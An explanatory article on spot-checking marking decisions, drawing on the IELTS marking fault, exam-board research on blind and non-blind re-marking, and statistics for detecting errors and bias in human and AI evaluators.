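IELTS told test takers that over 99% of tests were unaffected. That is true of the results, but only 98.8% of tests had entirely correct marks. Most of the errors had made scores too low. Thuy Nga reported for the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet that, according to IELTS, about 93% of the corrected tests had at least one skill score raised and 7% had one lowered. Of the wrong overall scores, 20,602 had been too low and 1,115 too high. Nearly all were wrong by half a band on the test's scale of 0 to 9.

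The faults went unnoticed for two years, until they came to light in September 2025 during what Ofqual calls an update to the error-monitoring system. Cambridge English reported them to Ofqual on 8 September. It later refunded anyone who had asked for an enquiry into an incorrect result. Any such enquiries had evidently not revealed the underlying faults.

An independent audit traced the causes to a modernisation programme that began in 2019. Cambridge English accepted that it had made changes without adequate analysis, documentation or testing. In 2020, after earlier failures, it had also given Ofqual assurances about its answer keys. It first planned to correct all results that were too low but only some that were too high. After Ofqual raised concerns, it corrected both.

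Ofqual fined Cambridge English £875,000, an amount reduced because of a settlement. Correcting the errors, compensating people and preventing a recurrence cost over £6 million more. After contacting immigration authorities, Cambridge English identified four people whose wrong results had affected their eligibility for a visa. All four later retook the test and met the requirement. Ofqual could not fully establish how far other organisations had relied on wrong results. Cambridge English must report on its improvements until October 2027 under an undertaking to Ofqual (2026).

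### How many checks would have found it

With 1.21% of tests affected, the formula gives a sample size of about 250. If someone had randomly chosen 250 tests from the whole period and independently re-marked them using the correct key, there would have been a 95% chance that at least one was an affected test.

A useful check would have happened earlier. The same figure applies to a sample from the first month only if the faults were spread evenly over the two years, so that they affected 1.21% of that month's tests too. If they were concentrated in later months, an early sample could easily have missed them. If the spread was even, checking ten tests a week would have reached 250 in less than six months. If the 7.8 million tests include paper ones, which these faults did not affect, a sample of only on-screen tests could have been smaller.

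Re-marking the sample would have been a modest amount of work. According to Cambridge English, the Listening and Reading papers have 40 questions each, so 250 tests contain 20,000 answers. If a person needs ten minutes to re-mark one test from the key, the whole sample takes about 42 hours.

But the person would have needed the original key, because re-marking with the keys that had reached the computer in the wrong order would have repeated the fault. A seed could also have missed the fault if someone had put it straight into the marking system with a correct key, because that key would have bypassed the faulty step. To test the whole process, a seed has to go through every step that a candidate's answer does.

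A single wrong mark would have justified an investigation, because a rule-based system with a correct key should make no mistakes. But an AI evaluator marking essays will sometimes disagree with a good reference mark, so one disagreement proves little. If a checker wanted to see at least three clear errors before investigating, they would need about 520 checks instead of 250 to have a 95% chance of finding them at the same fault rate.

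Rare faults are much harder to find. If the fault had affected only 1 test in 10,000, about 780 tests would have had wrong marks over the two years, and a checker would have needed about 30,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours. To find faults this rare, a checker has to choose tests that are more likely to have them.

### Sampling by type of decision

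In stratified sampling, the checker divides the decisions into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. This makes sure rare kinds of decision get enough checks. Question type would have been a natural way to group the IELTS decisions, because software may handle each type differently, and both faults were confined to four types.

Sampling equally from each question type can find a fault with fewer checks. If each affected test contained one wrongly marked answer, about 1 answer in 6,600 was wrongly marked, and a random sample would need about 20,000 answers for a 95% chance of including one. Now suppose, for illustration, that the test has 20 question types and the four faulty ones make up 5% of all answers. Within those four types, about 1 answer in 330 is wrongly marked. If the errors are spread evenly among the four, checking 250 answers from each, or 1,000 in total,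 gives the same 95% chance. A checker who doesn't know which types are faulty can take 250 answers from each of the 20, for a total of 5,000 instead of 20,000.

The saving comes from checking a larger share of rare types than of common ones. If the fault had been in a very common type, equal samples from each type would have done worse than a simple random draw. The checker must also account for the uneven sampling when she estimates the overall error rate. Suppose she checks 100 answers from a type that makes up 5% of the total and finds 3 errors, then checks 100 of the remaining answers and finds 1. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 2%. The correct estimate weights each group's error rate by its share of the total, which gives 0.05 × 3% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.1%.

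Awarding bodies also divide samples by grade. In *Exams Administration*, AQA asks schools for up to 30 recordings of the spoken language part of GCSE English, with at least 10 each at Distinction, Merit and Pass. OxfordAQA's *Detailed sampling arrangements for Non Exam Assessment (NEA) materials* (2024) has the same rule for its international version. A school with 55 Distinctions, 65 Merits and 50 Passes sends 10 of each, so the moderator sees all three standards.

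This design has two gaps. The school chooses the recordings, so it could send its most convincing examples of each grade. OxfordAQA also excludes students graded Unclassified, which is below a Pass, so moderators can find students the school wrongly passed but not those it wrongly failed. Similarly, an organisation that spot-checks only the work its AI evaluator approved won't find good work that the evaluator rejected.

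For an AI evaluator, useful strata are features that might change how it judges, such as the length of the submission, the model version or the verdict itself. Liao and colleagues found that AI evaluators became more inconsistent as rulesets grew, which is a good reason to add the length of the ruleset. NCFE's *External quality assurance sampling strategy* takes a similar approach to vocational qualifications, basing the sample size partly on the risks at each centre.

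Too many strata would leave too few checks in each. The rule of 3 applies to each stratum separately, so if 300 checks are divided equally among ten strata and find no faults, the fault rate in any one stratum could still be as high as about 10%. The checker can also divide the decisions only by features she has thought of, and an adversary will look for others. She should therefore draw some of her checks at random from all the decisions, so that every fault has a chance of being found, including kinds nobody expected.

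## Marking again without seeing the first mark

A checker can miss a faulty decision even when it is in her sample, and whether she notices the fault depends partly on what she can see. In blind second marking, she marks the answer again without seeing the first mark or the first marker's notes. In non-blind second marking, she sees both and decides whether she agrees with the mark.

A blind marker may make new slips, such as missing a point that the first marker's notes would have shown her, and someone has to prepare a clean copy. A non-blind marker may follow the first one. How much these problems matter depends on whether the second mark is meant to give the student a more accurate result or to check the first marker, since a method can do one well and the other badly.

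### How far a visible mark pulls

In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (1979), Murphy had two senior examiners re-mark 200 scripts, half of which still carried the original marks and comments. According to Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), the examiners' new marks differed from the originals by an average of 5.51 on the scripts with the marks and comments removed and 2.74 on the scripts that still had them. The two halves contained different scripts, which may explain some of the gap.

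A 2007 Cambridge experiment avoided this problem. In each of two GCSE subjects, two experienced examiners re-marked the same 200 scripts. Each examiner had clean copies of 100 scripts and copies of the other 100 with the original marks and comments. The scripts one examiner saw clean were the ones the other saw marked, so every script got one blind and one non-blind re-mark.

| | English (out of 40) | Classical Greek (out of 60) |
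|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the first mark, blind | 5.64 | 1.97 |
| Average difference, first mark visible | 1.84 | 0.67 |
| Exactly the same mark, blind | 3% | 17% |
| Exactly the same mark, first mark visible | 36% | 50% |

In both subjects, seeing the original mark reduced the average difference between the first and second marks by about two-thirds. In English, it also made two different standards look almost identical. The two English examiners gave an average of 3.2 marks more than the original markers when they marked blind, but only 0.65 more when they could see the original marks. We can't tell from the experiment whose standard was right, because the examiners had not gone through full standardisation.

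Some of this may not have been deference. A second marker who reads the notes can find a good reason for the mark that she would otherwise have missed. Both experiments removed marks and comments together, so they can't separate the two explanations. Non-blind marking didn't save time for the Cambridge examiners, who marked five or six scripts an hour with or without the first marker's marks and comments, although some had expected the annotated scripts to be quicker.

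### Whether the second opinion still adds anything

If the second marker is swayed by the first one's marks, averaging the two sets should achieve little. Fearnley tested this in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE* (2005), using 100 scripts each from a GCSE English paper and an AS business studies paper. He recruited 32 examiners per paper. Half marked clean copies. The other half worked in pairs, and the second examiner in each pair saw the first's marks and annotations. A senior examiner marked clean copies alone to provide the standard.

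Fearnley paired the clean-copy examiners first at random and then by targeting, which used records of their earlier marking to match severe examiners with lenient ones of similar consistency. All the pairs with visible marks were targeted, so the fair comparison is with the targeted clean-copy pairs.

| Average distance from the senior examiner's mark | One examiner | Average of a pair |
|---|---|---|
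| English, clean copies, random pairs | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| English, clean copies, targeted pairs | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| English, first marks visible, targeted pairs | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Business studies, clean copies, random pairs | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Business studies, clean copies, targeted pairs | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Business studies, first marks visible, targeted pairs | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Pairing examiners helped less when the second examiner could see the first one's marks, and in business studies it didn't help at all. The business studies result is weaker evidence than it looks, because both examiners in each pair tended to be generous, and averaging their marks doesn't correct for that. Examiners in that group gave an average of 28.2 marks, against 22.8 from the senior examiner. Seeing earlier marks can't have caused the generosity, because the first examiners, who saw nobody else's marks, were just as generous as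 the second.

The correlations are a clearer sign of influence. Four of the eight English pairs with visible marks had correlations above 0.92, while those between independent examiners ranged from about 0.45 to 0.85. Seniority may not have protected examiners much from this influence. Another senior examiner re-marked the English scripts after seeing the marks of two examiners who happened to be the most severe in their group. His average was 33.6, against 35.1 for the senior examiner who worked alone. The two senior examiners may simply have had different standards, but his marks had a correlation of 0.96 with one of the two sets of marks he had seen.

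Targeted pairs of markers did no better than random pairs. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) reports that Wood and Quinn found the same with English essays in 1976. People organising spot-checks can therefore assign checkers at random. Brooks also describes a 1966 biology experiment in which the average correlation was 0.64 between single markers and 0.84 between pairs. Later studies found smaller gains from double marking. Fearnley estimated his largest gain at about a sixth of a grade, and Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) concluded that recent studies showed only a slight improvement over single marking.

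### The case for letting the reviewer look

Suppose one competent examiner gives an essay 14 and another would give it 15. A blind re-mark by the second replaces one legitimate opinion with another. A reviewer who can see the 14 and the notes explaining it can leave the mark alone unless she finds a clear error, such as a page the first examiner missed. The notes also help her avoid errors of her own.

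In its 2015 trial, Ofqual compared methods of this kind, using 32 senior examiners and 280 scripts from three exam papers. It estimated each script's "true score" by averaging several blind re-marks. The original marks were within 2 marks of this score for 74% of scripts. In the best method, which raised that to 86%, two examiners marked blind and then agreed on a mark by telephone, which took about six extra minutes per script. Ordinary non-blind review came second, around 5 or 6 percentage points behind, and did better than a single blind re-mark.

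If anything, the comparison favoured blind marking, because the single blind marks were included in the averages used as the standard. Review was still more accurate, which supports that part of the argument. The evidence that review leaves legitimate opinions alone is weaker. Reviewers changed the total mark on between 69% and 79% of scripts in the three papers, mostly by a few marks. Yet at least some of these small changes improved accuracy, since the results moved further from the estimated true scores when Ofqual discarded changes of up to 2 or 3 marks.

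A simple model can explain why review improves marks but is a poor test of markers. Suppose the reviewer forms her own opinion and then moves a share *w* of the way towards the first mark. If both examiners have independent random errors with a standard deviation of *s*, the error in the reviewed mark has a standard deviation of

*s* × √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

With *w* at two-thirds, roughly as in the Cambridge experiment, this is about 0.75*s*. The reviewed mark is more accurate than a single blind mark because it is a weighted average of two opinions. But the difference between the two marks is only a third of what it would be under blind marking, so a first marker who is 3 marks too generous appears to be only 1 mark too generous. Marking blind and then averaging the two marks gives 0.71*s*, which is slightly better, and records the full difference between the marks.

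Moderators normally see the centre's marks. If those marks influence them as strongly as in these experiments, a centre that is 3 marks too generous would fall within a tolerance of 2. The experiments didn't involve moderators, so the effect could differ in size. Still, Ofqual cites two studies of senior examiners monitoring juniors, by Billington and by Meadows and Baird, and in both, the juniors looked more accurate when the seniors could see their marks.

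### An AI's mark and a colleague's mark

People may defer more to an AI's mark than to a colleague's, at least when the mark is too low. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to grade a student exercise that had already been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other, and a list showed which answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an algorithm had.

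When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own grades missed the fair grade by an average of 1.39 points under the colleague label and 1.59 under the AI label. In a regression, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%, although the raw averages differ by only 14%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. Human checkers might therefore be less likely to catch an AI evaluator that is too harsh than one that is too lenient.

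Teachers in both groups were wrong by about 1.5 points on average, compared with 3 points if they had accepted the 5 outright. The label saying who had given the mark made much less difference than this shared error. Goulas and colleagues had no group that graded without a suggested mark, so the visible 5 may not account for all of that error. A registered trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, includes such a group alongside teachers who see an AI's grade, with or without a short explanation.

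Showing people an AI's judgement can also make the AI look more accurate than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled items in subjective tasks, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers scored the model against these labels, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, was up to 0.56 higher in some categories than when they scored it against labels made without suggestions. An organisation that asks people to approve an AI evaluator's marks, and counts the approvals as evidence of accuracy, can overestimate the evaluator's accuracy in the same way.

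People can also give an AI too little weight. In an experiment described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have alone. Attitudes to AI seem to affect how well people check its work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitudes predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

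### When almost every mark is right

At a fault rate of 1.2%, about one decision in 83 is faulty. A checker who approves everything without reading it is right 98.8% of the time, so her overall accuracy is almost useless for judging how well she checks. A better measure is her catch rate, the share of faulty decisions she notices.

Checkers probably catch a low proportion of faults when faults are rare. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 1997 research by Parasuraman and Riley showing that people's vigilance fades when they monitor automation. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues gave university students a simulated flight task. The students cross-checked less when they had an automated recommendation, and they followed some recommendations they would not have made themselves.

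Warnings may help a little. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants warned that the AI could be wrong later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But saying afterwards that there were errors is easier than catching a particular one. The participants also thought the AI had been wrong more than 20% of the time, so they had many more chances to notice an error than someone who meets one in 83.

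Asking checkers whether the AI's mark influenced them is unlikely to show whether it did. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties after seeing listing prices that the researchers had manipulated. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the prices influenced them as strongly as they influenced students. The agents largely denied this influence, although the students admitted it.

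### Judging first and looking second

A spot-check can be as independent as blind marking and still let the checker correct her own slips. She first reads the submission and the mark scheme, and records a mark with a brief reason. She then sees the AI's mark and its reasons, records a second mark, and notes what changed her mind, if anything did. The organisation should use her first mark to measure the AI evaluator, and her second to decide what happens to that piece of work.

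Marking before seeing the first mark also makes agreeing as much work as disagreeing. When Beck and colleagues required participants to supply the correct figure for each error they flagged, the participants accepted more wrong figures. A checker who has to give her own mark every time has less to gain by letting an error through.

The two records show how much the AI's mark influences hers. If she gives 12, sees that the AI gave 16 and settles on 14, she has moved halfway to the AI's mark. She may have been right to move if the AI's reasons pointed to a paragraph she had missed. If she can't name anything she missed, she has probably deferred to the AI. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests measuring this "rubber-stamp effect" across a whole group by comparing labels people produced alone with labels they approved after seeing a model's.

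Judging first probably adds little time for exam answers and short labelling tasks, since seeing the earlier judgement didn't make people faster in either the Cambridge experiment or the 410-person one. It may add more for a long research report or a large piece of software, because the AI's reasons can lead a checker straight to the few passages that decide the verdict. If judging every sampled report blind isn't practical, the checker can judge a random part of the sample blind and review the rest with the AI's reasons visible. Only the blind part should count towards the estimate of the evaluator's accuracy.

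### Testing the checkers

An organisation can test its checkers much as awarding bodies test examiners with seeds. It takes answers with well-established definitive marks, attaches a false AI mark and plausible reasons to each, and puts them in the checkers' queue. The share of these false marks that a checker rejects estimates her catch rate. Because she records one judgement before seeing the AI's mark and one after, the test also shows whether she missed a fault from the start or saw it and then accepted the AI's mark.

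Planted errors have to look like the other items in the queue. Brooks describes an American experiment in which examiners could recognise the test scripts because they were photocopies, and some examiners admitted treating them differently. Some false marks should be too high and others too low, because the Greek teachers handled the two differently. The organisation must also remove every false mark before it can affect a real result.

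The catch rate changes what a sample can show. The 95% chance of catching the IELTS faults with 250 checks assumed a checker who misses nothing. If she catches only 60% of the faults she sees, the effective fault rate is 0.012 × 0.6 = 0.0072, and the chance that she finds at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0072)²⁵⁰ ≈ 84%

| Catch rate | Chance that 250 checks find a fault | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
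| 100% | 95% | 249 |
| 90% | 93% | 276 |
| 60% | 84% | 415 |
| 30% | 59% | 831 |

If the organisation can get 500 judgements from people who each catch 60% of faults, it is more likely to find a fault by checking 500 decisions once (97%) than by checking 250 decisions twice (92%), assuming that the two checkers miss faults independently.

A small number of planted errors won't measure the catch rate precisely. If a checker catches 18 of 30, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 78%, which puts the chance of finding a fault in 250 checks between 72% and 90%. With 100 planted errors, which the organisation can spread over several rounds, the range for her catch rate narrows to about 50% to 70%. If planted errors make up a noticeable share of the queue, they may also make checkers more alert, and then the measured catch rate holds only while the planting continues.

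The queue also needs test answers with correct AI marks, because a checker who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. In 250 checks at a 1.2% fault rate, about 3 decisions are faulty and 247 are sound. A checker who catches 60% of the faulty decisions and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones will reject about 14, of which only about 2 are faulty. Someone has to recheck her rejections before anyone acts on them.

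An average catch rate can also hide the kinds of fault a checker misses. Suppose there are five equally common kinds, and a checker always notices three and never notices the other two. Her catch rate is 60%, but checking more decisions will not help her find the kinds she misses. The organisation should therefore plant several kinds of fault and record the catch rate for each. If a checker keeps missing one kind, the organisation can give some of the decisions to a colleague who has shown that she can spot it.

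## Telling systematic error from ordinary disagreement

A checker who has marked a sample blind has two marks for each answer, her own and the AI evaluator's. Many of the pairs will differ, as two competent people's marks would, so a single gap of three marks can't show whether the evaluator has a systematic fault. She has to look for patterns across the sample, and she will miss some of them if she calculates only an average or an agreement rate.

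### Reading paired marks

In this invented sample, the checker and the AI have each marked 12 answers out of 20.

| Answer | Checker | AI | AI minus checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| 6 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 7 | 12 | 13 | +1 |
| 8 | 13 | 12 | −1 |
| 9 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 15 | −1 |
| 11 | 17 | 14 | −3 |
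| 12 | 19 | 16 | −3 |

She should start with the average difference, keeping the plus and minus signs, because it measures general severity or leniency. Here it is +0.25. The differences have a standard deviation of about 2, so the average of 12 has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of about 0.6. The average shows no clear lean, although 12 pairs are too few to rule out a lean of one mark in either direction.

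The spread of the differences looks normal too. It is smaller than the 2.8 marks between two people in the earlier example.

She can see the fault by comparing weak answers with strong ones. The AI gave the five weakest answers 2 marks too many on average and the five strongest 1.6 too few. A straight line fitted to the data has a slope of 0.59, so the AI's mark rose by only about 0.6 for each extra mark from the checker. Its marks bunch towards the middle, which mostly harms the best students.

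Part of this slope may come from the checker's own errors. If she marks an answer too generously, it moves down this table towards the strong answers, and the AI looks severe on it. If her marks have a random error of 2 marks, even an AI that didn't bunch its marks would show a slope of about 0.81 here. To avoid this, she can have a colleague also mark the answers blind, then sort them by the colleague's marks and compare the AI's marks with her own. Her errors then no longer affect the order.

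Many automated markers bunch their marks because of how developers build them. Developers fit a formula to predict human marks as closely as possible, and when the features of an answer are a weak guide to its mark, the formula predicts a mark near the average. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, guidance from an American testing organisation, gives an invented example. On a scale of 1 to 5, the human marks had a standard deviation of 0.96 and the machine's 0.70, and people gave more 1s and 5s. A language model that works only from instructions has no such formula, so the checker has to measure whether it bunches.

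### Splitting the differences by question and date

An average can also hide faults that affect only one question or one period. The next invented example has 200 checks, 25 for each question in each month, and shows the average of the AI's mark minus the checker's mark.

| | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Question 2 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −1.6 | −1.8 |

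The overall average difference is only −0.05, but the average on question 2 fell from +0.4 in the first two months to −1.7 in the last two. If individual differences have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of that 2.1-mark fall is 0.6, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The much smaller difference between +0.4 and +0.7 on question 1 could easily be chance.

Splitting the data many ways produces false alarms. If a checker tests 20 separate groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, she has a 64% chance of at least one even when the evaluator treats every group correctly. She can demand stronger evidence from each group, but then she needs nearly twice as many checks to detect the same bias. It often takes fewer checks to draw a fresh sample only from the groups that look suspicious. Each fresh sample has to be large enough to settle the question by itself, because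 the checker chose that group for its extreme first result.

### What correlations and agreement rates leave out

In the table of 12 answers, the correlation between the two sets of marks is 0.96, despite the bunching. It would still be 0.96 if the AI had given every answer three marks fewer, because correlation measures how closely the two sets rise and fall together, and a constant gap doesn't affect that. *Quantifying marker agreement* (Bramley, 2007) gives an invented example with a 20-mark essay, in which the correlation between a marker and the principal examiner is 0.90, yet the marker is about one mark harsher on average and several marks differ by three or more.

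Agreement rates hide the direction of errors, just as the average error did for markers A, B and C. Suppose two evaluators mark a paper of 60 short questions, and each has a 90% agreement rate with the correct marks and is one mark out the other 10% of the time. Evaluator F's errors are too high or too low at random, and typically leave a student's total about 2.4 marks out. Evaluator G's errors are all too low, so the average student loses 6 marks.

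Bramley therefore recommends publishing the distribution of differences, or at least their average and spread. In one of his invented examples, a marker gives the correct mark to 70 of 90 answers, too low a mark to 14 and too high a mark to 6. The agreement rate of 78% doesn't show that the marker may lean towards severity. The lean is uncertain because, if errors in both directions were equally likely, 20 errors would still split at least this unevenly about one time in nine.

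He is also sceptical of Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that measures how far agreement exceeds chance. An awarding body already expects its examiners to do better than chance, and it needs to know how far their marks are from the correct ones.

### How many checks reveal a constant bias

The number of checks needed depends on the size of the bias, *b*, and the standard deviation of the differences, *s*. For the usual test it is

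*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / *b*)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate. The checker reports a bias only if the average difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when there is no bias. The 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a bias of size *b*, known as the test's power. With a standard deviation of 3 marks, the formula gives these numbers:

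| Constant bias | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 2 marks | 18 |
| 1 mark | 71 |
| Half a mark | 283 |
| A quarter of a mark | 1,131 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many checks. Even with 71 checks, she will miss a one-mark bias one time in five. Reducing that to one time in twenty takes 117 checks.

The chance that an alarm is right also depends on how common bias is. Suppose an organisation tests 100 evaluators with 71 checks each, and 10 of them have a one-mark bias. It will flag about 8 of those 10 and about 4 or 5 of the 90 unbiased ones, so more than a third of its alarms will be false. It is therefore worth checking a second sample before anyone changes thousands of marks.

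The same test is very bad at finding large errors in a few answers. Suppose an evaluator gives 10 marks too many to 1% of answers and is unbiased on the rest. This raises the average by only 0.1 marks and slightly widens the spread of differences, so the formula requires about 7,800 checks. Yet 71 checks have a 51% chance of including at least one of these answers, by the sampling formula used earlier.

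She can use this by rereading every answer with a large gap, whatever the average is. If she investigates gaps of at least 8 marks, only about three-quarters of the over-awarded answers will reach that threshold, because her own mark and the evaluator's also contain random error. She needs about 400 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one over-awarded answer. Those checks will also turn up about three ordinary disagreements of that size, which she has to read and dismiss. The average difference is a good test for general bias, but to find faults in a few answers she has to look at the largest gaps one by one.

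### Studies of how to find bad examiners

Awarding bodies have studied how many scripts they need to re-mark. In *The Effect of Sample Size on Increased Precision in Detecting Errant Marking*, Al-Bayatti and Jones (2005) used 98 scripts from a national English test for 14-year-olds, each marked out of 30. They compared the marks of a graduate, a teacher and an experienced marker with those of a senior examiner, which served as the standard. They also simulated a marker with larger errors as a worst case.

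| Difference to detect | Graduate | Teacher | Experienced marker | Simulated marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 marks | 21 scripts | 15 | 13 | 34 |
| 3 marks | 11 | 8 | 7 | 16 |
| 4 marks | 7 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 marks | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

At the time, AQA re-marked 25 scripts per examiner, 10 at the start and 15 halfway through, so these results suggested that this was enough for all three real markers. But the examiners chose the first 10 themselves, so they could send the scripts they had marked most carefully.

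These script counts are too low for detecting severity or leniency. Al-Bayatti and Jones ignored the direction of each error and tested whether the average size was above zero. The test would flag almost anyone who made mistakes, because even a marker whose errors cancel out has an average error size above zero. For the three real markers, that average was between 3.3 and 4.5 marks. Based on the published averages and spreads, the experienced marker's errors would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 marks if we kept their direction and assumed no bias. With that much variation, detecting a two-mark bias takes about 28 scripts instead of 13, using the one-sided test that their figures appear to come from.

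Awarding bodies often count how many marks fall outside the tolerance, which also ignores whether each mark was too high or too low. Suppose an evaluator's differences from the checker have a standard deviation of 3 marks, and a rule flags the evaluator if at least 3 of 25 answers differ by more than 6 marks. The rule gives a false alarm about 10% of the time when there is no bias, and detects a two-mark bias only 43% of the time. Testing the average difference on the same 25 answers gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects the bias about 90% of the time.

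Double marking adds another source of false alarms, since the second examiner may be wrong. Pinot de Moira's simulation of a 27-mark essay, described earlier, also compared the results of seeding and double marking on individual essays. With a tolerance of 4 marks, two ordinary examiners differed by more than the tolerance on 37% of essays. In about three-fifths of those cases, the examiner being checked was within 4 marks of the senior examiner, so the alarm was false.

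Double marking also missed about a third of the essays on which the examiner was more than 4 marks from the senior mark, because the two ordinary examiners' marks were too close to each other to raise an alarm. A wider tolerance raised fewer alarms, but a larger share of them were false, about eight in nine at a tolerance of 8 marks. All these figures depend on treating the senior examiner's mark as correct, which isn't always safe. But they are a good reason to have a third person read the essay before anyone blames the examiner or the AI.

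### Comparing markers without re-marking

When an awarding body distributes answers at random, every marker should receive work of about the same quality. A marker whose average is unusually low is probably severe, and the awarding body can see this from the live marks before a senior examiner re-marks anything. Bell, Bramley and colleagues tested this approach at Cambridge in *Quality control of marking*, using simulated marks for a GCSE leisure and tourism paper with 3,200 candidates.

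In one simulation, 16 markers ranged from lenient to severe. A simple comparison of their average marks put them in almost the right order, with a few small mistakes near the middle. This worked because each marker marked about 200 answers to each question. Marks on a typical six-mark question had a standard deviation of about 1.5, so chance would usually move a marker's average by only about 0.1 marks. In another simulation, each of 12 markers was severe or lenient on just one question, and the comparison clearly identified the right marker every time.

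Erratic markers were harder to find. Bell and colleagues looked for unusually widely spread marks, since random errors should add to the spread. This method identified the erratic marker on the simpler questions, sometimes narrowly, but failed on the questions with longer answers. That is a serious gap because those questions require the most judgement from markers.

They also tried a Rasch model, which estimates how able each student is, how hard each question is and how severe each marker is, all on one scale. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, explain that under this model, one judge's 3 may be worth about the same as another's 5. The model is most useful when work isn't allocated to markers at random. If one marker gives low marks to a school where other markers also give low marks, the students may be weaker. The model can distinguish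 weaker students from a severe marker only if markers' work overlaps enough to connect them, for example through shared students or questions.

The scale uses logits, or logarithms of odds. If an average marker is equally likely to give a student either of two adjacent marks, a marker who is 0.4 logits more severe has about a 40% chance of giving the higher mark rather than the lower. The Rasch model put all 16 simulated markers in the right order, but Bell and colleagues thought the simple averages were accurate enough for deciding whose work to check first. They had generated the marks with a close relative of the Rasch model, so the Rasch model may do less well on real marks. Real markers also differ by degrees, rather than being either perfectly sound or clearly biased, so any threshold will miss some bad markers and flag some good ones.

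A separate problem is that small groups often have extreme averages by chance. A multilevel model reduces this problem by pulling each group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has few checks. For example, suppose that true biases typically vary between groups by about 1 mark around an average of zero, and individual differences have a standard deviation of 3 marks. A group with 5 checks and an average of −3 gets an estimate of about −1.1, while a group with 100 checks and the same average gets about −2.8. This makes false alarms from small groups less likely, but it also understates any real bias in them.

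The model can also show where errors come from. *Seeds of Doubt* (Pinot de Moira, 2013) analysed 52,991 marks that examiners gave to seeds on 3,351 questions. The number of marks available explained about 18% of the variation in the size of the errors. Of the rest, 61% was between individual answers and marking occasions, 22% between questions and 17% between papers. Some questions stood out, such as an essay about Islam on which examiners' errors were on average nearly half a mark larger than on comparable religious studies essays. The analysis couldn't show whether the question, the mark scheme or a shortage of expert examiners was responsible. Breaking an AI evaluator's errors down by question is therefore worthwhile, but it may leave most of them unexplained.

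These methods find markers who differ from other markers. If one AI evaluator marks everything, there are no other markers to compare it with, so its average could be two marks too low without looking unusual. An organisation can give random shares of the work to different models and compare their averages, but the models may share a bias. The organisation still needs human marks to find out which models, if any, mark to the right standard.

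### Why human–AI differences need their own test

Organisations often accept an AI marker if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The guidance that Williamson reviews warns against this, and ETS explains why. When an awarding body assigns human markers at random, each marker's quirks affect students of every kind, so the differences between markers aren't consistently linked to who the student is. But an AI that marks everyone can penalise the same kind of student every time.

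In the earlier example of random errors, the average squared difference was 8 between two people's marks and 5 between a person's and the AI's. Now suppose the AI also takes 3 marks off every answer by a student writing in a second language, and these students are a fifth of the total. The average squared difference between the AI's marks and a person's stays at 5 for the other students but rises to 5 + 3² = 14 for this group. The overall average is 6.8, so the AI still agrees with people more closely than they agree with each other, despite this bias.

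Breaking the results down by group would quickly reveal this. A random sample of 200 answers would include about 40 by second-language writers, and their average difference would be about −3, with a standard error of only 0.35. ETS recommends comparing human and machine marks for every relevant group. In one of its hypothetical cases, a question showed a gap for one ethnic group and had poor statistics overall, so the testing programme stopped using it for reported scores.

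Even this comparison can't reveal a prejudice that the people and the AI share. To detect one, the checker would need other evidence, such as whether the group's marks match its results on multiple-choice questions in the same subject.

### Drift in people and changes of version

People's standards usually move slowly. ETS lists growing experience and subtle changes in training among the causes. It suggests measuring this drift by mixing answers from earlier years into the current queue and comparing the new marks with the old. In its invented example, the people running a writing test re-mark 2,000 old answers a year this way. They investigate if the average for answers that originally got the same mark has moved by more than 0.25 on the five-point scale.

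That rule could give false alarms at the ends of the scale. An answer that originally got a 5 can't get a higher mark, so any disagreement lowers the average. If a second marker on the same day would have given a 4 to one in five of those answers, their average on re-marking would be 4.8 even without any drift. The programme should compare the new marks with those a second marker gave at the time.

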